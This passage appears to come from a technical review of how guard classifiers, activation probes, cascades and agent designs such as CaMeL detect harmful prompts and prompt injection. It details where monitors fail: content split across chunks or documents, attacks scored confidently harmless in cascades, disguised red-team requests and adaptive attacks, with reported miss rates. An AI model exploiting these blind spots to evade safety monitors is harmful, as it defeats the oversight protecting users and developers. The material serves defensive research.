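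Language models that read the whole message did much better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.4 out of 100 on the benchmark's main measure. A model with 4 billion parameters rose from 7.7 to 79.8 after training on the task, so a small guard can learn to combine cues. Human reviewers scored only 23.0 without help, which suggests that human review of such messages would often fail. But the benchmark didn't compare whole messages with chunks, so it doesn't measure how much chunking loses. Because the two limits are so close, some groups of cues may also reveal only slightly more than the strongest cue alone.

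The cues can also be spread across documents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies groups of AI agents in which no single agent holds the sensitive fact, but someone who questions several of them can work it out. A filter that scores every document in full, but separately, would still miss a fact split up this way.

### What overlap and larger windows change

Overlap helps with facts that are close together. With the overlapping 512-token windows from the earlier example, two facts always share a window if the stretch of text containing both is at most 257 tokens long. If the stretch is between 258 and 512 tokens, whether they share a window depends on where it falls relative to the window boundaries. If it is longer than 512 tokens, they never do. Starting a new window at every token would raise the guaranteed length only to 512 and would require scoring far more windows.

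Larger windows let a guard judge more text at once. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for prompts, describes splitting an input into overlapping windows, judging each one independently, and flagging the input if any window is unsafe. With 4,096-token windows starting every 2,048 tokens, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes. Because of the delay this adds, the paper recommends the method mainly for monitoring after the fact. It also states that the method catches harmful requests spread across a long input, but reports no measurement of this. Because the guard judges each window independently, it can catch only requests that leave enough evidence in at least one window.

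A window large enough for the whole text removes this limit but brings back the dilution measured in LongGuard. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a guard that first judges the whole text and, if it finds nothing, may then judge segments of 64 to 512 words separately. The segment size depends on the length of the text.

On the main benchmark, this raised six guards' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64.9 to 82.0. Across all five test sets, two guards gained about 40 points on average, while two that already did well on long texts gained less than two points or nothing. The extra passes required more computation. The main benchmark put each harmful text in one place, so the gain shows that using segments counters dilution but provides little evidence about harmful meaning spread over several segments.

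### A small guard in front of a large model

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page lists a 512-token window for the classifier and recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Each segment is scored independently, so text in one can't affect the score of another. The language model behind the guard receives the whole prompt at once, and its attention can connect any two parts. The longest prompts in the Gemini experiments had about a million tokens, or roughly 2,000 segments for a 512-token guard. *Prompt Overflow* (May 2026) found that guards of the kind developers deploy have this mismatch between what the guard inspects and what the model reads.

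The limit applies less strictly to activation probes. A probe may score each token separately, but the vector it scores comes from a model that has already processed the preceding text, so the score can reflect a connection between distant passages, though it may not. Kramár and colleagues tested conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. Their selected probe, which uses rolling means, missed 26.25% of these conversations and 8.58% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 13.51% and 8.58%, respectively. Since the conversations end with openly malicious requests, they should be easier to catch than content that is harmless at every point.

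### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Running a capable language model on every input is expensive, so a two-stage cascade uses a cheap detector for most inputs and a language model for the rest. In the Gemini work, the detector is a probe with two thresholds. The system passes an input if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is at or above the upper one, and otherwise lets the language model decide.

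With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone while consulting Flash on only about 8% of inputs. Kramár and colleagues also report a lower error than Flash's at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. A cascade can beat both of its parts because they make different mistakes:

| Test prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
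| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Known jailbreak methods, missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming, missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The "error" is a weighted average in which false positives on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed attacks. The paper's introduction reports a lower miss rate, but the chart it refers to shows the weighted error. The margins of error also overlap at most settings, so the evidence that the cascade uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

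The main objection to cascades is that inputs that the lightweight detector confidently scores as harmless never reach the language model. If 5% of attacks score below the lower threshold, the cascade misses at least 5%, however good the language model is. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews deployed safeguards, also notes that the strong classifier receives only what the lightweight one flags. The problem matters in practice because the prompt-injection classifiers that Biswas tested were usually confident about the attacks they missed. If the lightweight detector scores chunks separately, the cascade also misses meaning that spans several chunks.

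A developer can escalate a wider range of scores, but this adds latency. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a cascade that escalates any text whose score lies within a set margin of the decision threshold. For toxic language, the threshold was 0.15, so a margin of 0.05 sent texts scoring between 0.10 and 0.20 to the last stage. Widening the margin to 0.15 sent every text scoring from 0 to 0.30, so the faster classifier could no longer clear any text by itself. Most texts then went to the last stage, and latency rose from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds.

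### Attacks that disguise the request

For the automated red-teaming results in the table, a language model disguised known attack requests, and an automatic check confirmed that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, Flash missed 20.65%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive judge, missed 33.87%. The prompts were short, so dilution by long padding doesn't explain the misses. One probe missed only 3.94%, but it also flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts.

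The final version of this test made one attempt per request and didn't adjust the wording in response to the detector's verdicts. An attacker who can adjust it may do better. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. Their probes make monitoring much cheaper, but a developer can't assume from a low miss rate on a fixed set of attacks that a determined attacker will also rarely succeed.

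### Checking the output

A system can also check the model's output. Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for the prompt and another that read the response without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces them with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the response as the model writes it. This helps with scattered content because the model often has to combine the parts to answer, and the result is easier to recognize than the separate parts.

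Anthropic asked red-teamers, who test a system by trying to break it, to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

| Safeguard | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
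| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding two is weak evidence that the exchange classifier alone is an improvement. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is stronger evidence of improvement, although the questions, rewards and protected models changed between tests. Experts outside the reward programme also broke the cascade of two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

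The exchange classifier increased the compute used by the safeguards by half. The cascade that used the least compute more than offset this increase, with its probe sending about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. *Exstill* cites Anthropic's estimate that its classifiers add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

Checking a response while the user reads it has another drawback. According to *FreoStream* (2026), guards that judge each token as it appears block harmless but sensitive answers and miss some attacks, because the later text isn't available yet. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks each sentence before releasing it, which gives the guard more context but delays the text. If a planted passage only makes the model repeat a false statement, a harm classifier may find nothing to flag in the response.

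### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

CaMeL is a design for AI agents built on the assumption that some malicious instructions will get past every filter. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. Another reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy. The model that writes the program never reads web pages, so an instruction in a page can't add a step, no matter how long the page is or how many chunks the instruction spans. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, with comparable task performance.

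With CaMeL, the program has to handle a tool's output before any model has seen it, so someone must document the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that this documentation was necessary for reasonable performance on two benchmarks, but describes it as a modest, one-time task. CaMeL controls only actions, so a false claim on a web page can still end up in the agent's answer.

### Recording where data came from

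*ROPE* (2026) uses recorded sources to decide which data may fill each field of a tool call. Because the check depends on where a value came from, neither padding nor wording that fools a classifier helps an attacker pass it.

However, strict rules about origins block legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, which is an untrusted document. ROPE therefore adjusts the trust for each field based on the user's request to recover usefulness that a fixed rule would lose. The loss can be large, as in Karunanidhi's memory tests when the needed evidence came from untrusted sources.

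If the user wrote both paragraphs of the patient's letter, source records don't help, because all of the text comes from a trusted source. Catching the disclosure before the letter goes out requires a check on the two paragraphs together.
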